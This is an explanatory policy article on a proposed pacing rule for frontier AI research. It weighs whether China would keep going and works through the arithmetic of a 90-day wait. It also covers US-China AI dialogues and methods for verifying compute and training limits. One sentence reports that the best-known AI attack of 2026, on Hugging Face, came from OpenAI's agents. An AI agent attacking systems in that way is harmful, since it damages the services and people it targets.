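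Anthropic has adopted a weaker version itself. It keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, and it has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei presents such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Some critics think this is far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) want the government to prepare for pacing but aren't sure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. If AI research crossed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to making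 automation safer or spreading existing AI faster.

Trump could veto any binding legislation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

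### Who would profit?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made the same charge, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that only companies with large legal teams could afford such rules, so the incumbents would write them and shut out newcomers.

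The charge has some merit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its other proposals, such as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would weaken cheap Chinese competitors. A law would also help Anthropic by making American rivals wait too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind a rival moving at that speed.

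But Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, and the company that had to wait would be one that had just trained a much stronger model. It would therefore be an odd way to keep out small newcomers, at least until one of them reached the frontier. Trump's objection also conflicts with Sacks's, since Trump said strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and Sacks suggests they would profit from it.

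The plan's opponents also have interests. Google benefits when Anthropic delays a model. Start-ups gain from cheap models and few rules, and Trump has said he would not accept regulation that destroys "trillions of dollars of value". Nearly everyone in the dispute stands to make or lose money, so motives are a poor guide to who is right about China.

### Would China keep going?

If the United States delayed AI development briefly, the safest assumption is that China would keep going. ABC News reports that China's leaders want faster AI development and technological self-reliance, though they also speak of controlling the risks. Chinese companies compete hard with each other and would have no commercial reason to wait for Anthropic.

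It is less clear whether China would keep going during a longer, negotiated slowdown. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies a mathematical race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to Amodei's plan. In the case that fits the plan, the leader would like to pause but the follower would use the pause to overtake. According to the article, this situation ends in the model when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The article therefore criticises Amodei's September essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing. This is only a result in a model, but it fits the events of the summer, when a frightening incident changed the minds of American executives who had resisted slowing down for years.

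### The arithmetic of a 90-day wait

Most estimates from 2026 put the backward-looking gap between American and Chinese models at four to eight months. In the worst case for the United States, all American progress stops during the wait while Chinese developers continue at full speed, and China gains the full length of the wait.

| American lead before the wait | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
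| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |

A single wait would therefore leave the United States ahead, although in the least favourable case it would use up three-quarters of the lead. The true loss could be much smaller, because Amodei's rule doesn't stop research. It only withholds the new model's help. If that help would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days costs

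W × (1 − 1/s) days.

With a 90-day wait, a company loses 18 days if the new model would make research 25% faster, 45 days if it would double the speed, and 81 days if it would make research ten times as fast. The loss never exceeds the length of the wait, however large the speed-up.

The loss could also be smaller because the follower learns from the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Chinese progress depends on new American work. If American progress stopped for 90 days, Chinese developers would then close the gap by 45 days rather than 90. This effect would be delayed, because a developer six months behind still has six months of American progress to catch up with, much of it already public. Dependence on American work therefore matters less for how fast China catches up than for what happens after it does. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing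 the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

### When the loss could be larger

The calculation above covers one wait, but the rule would apply to every much stronger model. If two such models a year each doubled the speed of research, the waits would shorten the lead by 90 days a year. A six-month lead that otherwise stayed constant would be gone after two years.

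Faster AI research would make this worse. Suppose automation made research ten times as fast, so that a generation of models that takes six months today took 18 days. A 90-day wait would then be five times as long as the work it interrupted. A rival that skipped the waits could go through six generations while the careful country went through one. The rival's shortage of chips would slow it down, but a speed limit that only one country observes sets that country back more as self-improvement gets stronger, and Amodei designed the limit for when self-improvement is strong.

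In his September essay, he also wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is far more time than one wait provides, and two to four times a six-month lead, so the United States could not gain it by slowing down on its own unless something slowed China too.

Amodei proposes to extend the American lead with stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft and distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), and limits on Chinese access to data centres abroad. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the lead, to gain time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations. If these measures work, they could let the US slow down without losing its lead, but past controls have not widened the gap between American and Chinese models.

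The lead might also be smaller than it looks. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but most measurements show a shorter lead. In July, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. If that were true, the United States could lose first place during a 90-day wait. But Epoch AI's score for Kimi K3, one of those models, put it four to five months behind, so "weeks" probably reflects its best benchmarks rather than its general capability.

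Theft of model weights would matter more than any measurement error. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If so, it could use a new model for research immediately, while the American developer was still waiting. He offers no proof, but the possibility affects the case for a delay. Anthropic says it is using its six-week postponement partly to secure the next model's weights. If that prevented a theft, the six-week delay would protect a lead of several months.

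### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Supporters of the China argument often treat losing first place as a disaster in itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead (The New Indian Express). Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

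Unless a short lead can become permanent, a Chinese lead of a few weeks would resemble the changes in rank that already happen among American companies several times a year. A large, lasting Chinese advantage would be far more worrying, but a single 90-day wait would not produce one.

Bessent also argues that AI attacks come from Chinese models, so the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Strong American models do help defenders, but the best-known AI attack of 2026, on Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's agents.

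### What the two governments have agreed

Slowing down is much easier if both countries do it, because the pauses can then last as long as the danger requires. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but so far not about the pace of its development.

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led a new dialogue on AI in the United States, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive (Zhang 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

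Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's new name for all AI, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. UDN reported that officials had set the next round for 27 November.

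Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) calls Xi's tone more measured.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond the 2024 nuclear pledge, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he opposed any "globalist regulation".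 Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### What China says

In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese officials take a broad view of those risks. In his September article, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named cyberattacks and data leaks alongside threats to China's political and ideological security, such as faked recordings that spread "political rumors". The two governments may therefore both want "safety" but have different priorities.

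Some Chinese researchers share Western worries about an AI catastrophe. Senior figures in Chinese AI signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts behind China's safety association, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan, appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. These experts advise the government but do not speak for it. The association does show that Beijing will discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, its traditional venue.

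Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's plan. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times described his September essay as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. The plan offered coordination but also demanded stricter export controls, so Beijing could easily see it as a way to keep China second.

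The chip dispute was also getting worse. The US rule on remote access to advanced chips came out on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to it. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Global Times that Washington had to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. The summit ended with a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

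The United States can use chip controls to bargain with China or to stay ahead of it. Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve the US position in treaty talks. They can do so only if the US is willing to relax them in return for something, and Amodei wants to keep them in place even while coordinating with China.

### What an agreement would have to check

Neither government would slow down on the other's word alone. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third would limit how fast AI improves itself, and he models it on the US-Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but the pace of AI self-improvement is much harder to observe.

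| What to check | Possible methods | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | They don't show what the computers are doing, and small sites look ordinary |
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, location checks | Smuggled chips, and chips made inside the country that has promised restraint |
| Large training runs | Records kept by the chips, spot checks | Developers must reveal sensitive details, and hidden chips keep no records for inspectors |
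| AI used in AI research | Evaluators inside companies, interviews with staff | Access exposes trade secrets, and the work can move to another site |

The first check is easier when the training run is large. A three-month run like Grok 4's would take 160,000 H100s. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need over 220 megawatts, which requires a site that satellites can easily find. A run the size of Qwen3-Max's would need only about 7 megawatts and would fit into an ordinary data centre. Any limit would also have to fall over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 160,000 chips today would take 20,000 in two years.

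To check what a known site is doing, researchers have proposed a method that works roughly like this:

1. During training, the chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run.
3. Inspectors choose a few points at random and have a short stretch of training repeated from there.
4. If the result matches the next fingerprint, that part of the record is genuine.

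Random checks can be very effective. If 1% of chips are doing forbidden work, a check of 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But inspectors can choose only from chips they know about, so a secret data centre full of Huawei or smuggled Nvidia chips would never be in the sample. China would have to open its chip production to inspection, and the United States would have to do the same with its much larger stock.

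The use of AI in research, which Amodei's waiting period would restrict, is the hardest thing to check. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to tell the difference, and several companies in the United States have admitted them. But thezvi finds that these companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because they want to protect their intellectual property. If American companies limit what American evaluators can see, they would hardly show more to inspectors sent by Beijing, and DeepSeek would be just as reluctant to admit inspectors sent by Washington.

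Better technology could reduce this problem by confirming that a developer is following the rules without revealing how its model works. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up research on this technology to make an agreement between rivals possible. The July letter asked for much the same preparation.

Until those tools exist, an agreement could cover only activities that each side can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where the other side could not reliably detect them. A first AI treaty might similarly cap the largest training runs and allow smaller ones. It would slow the most visible part of the race, but not the automated research that led Amodei to call for a speed limit.
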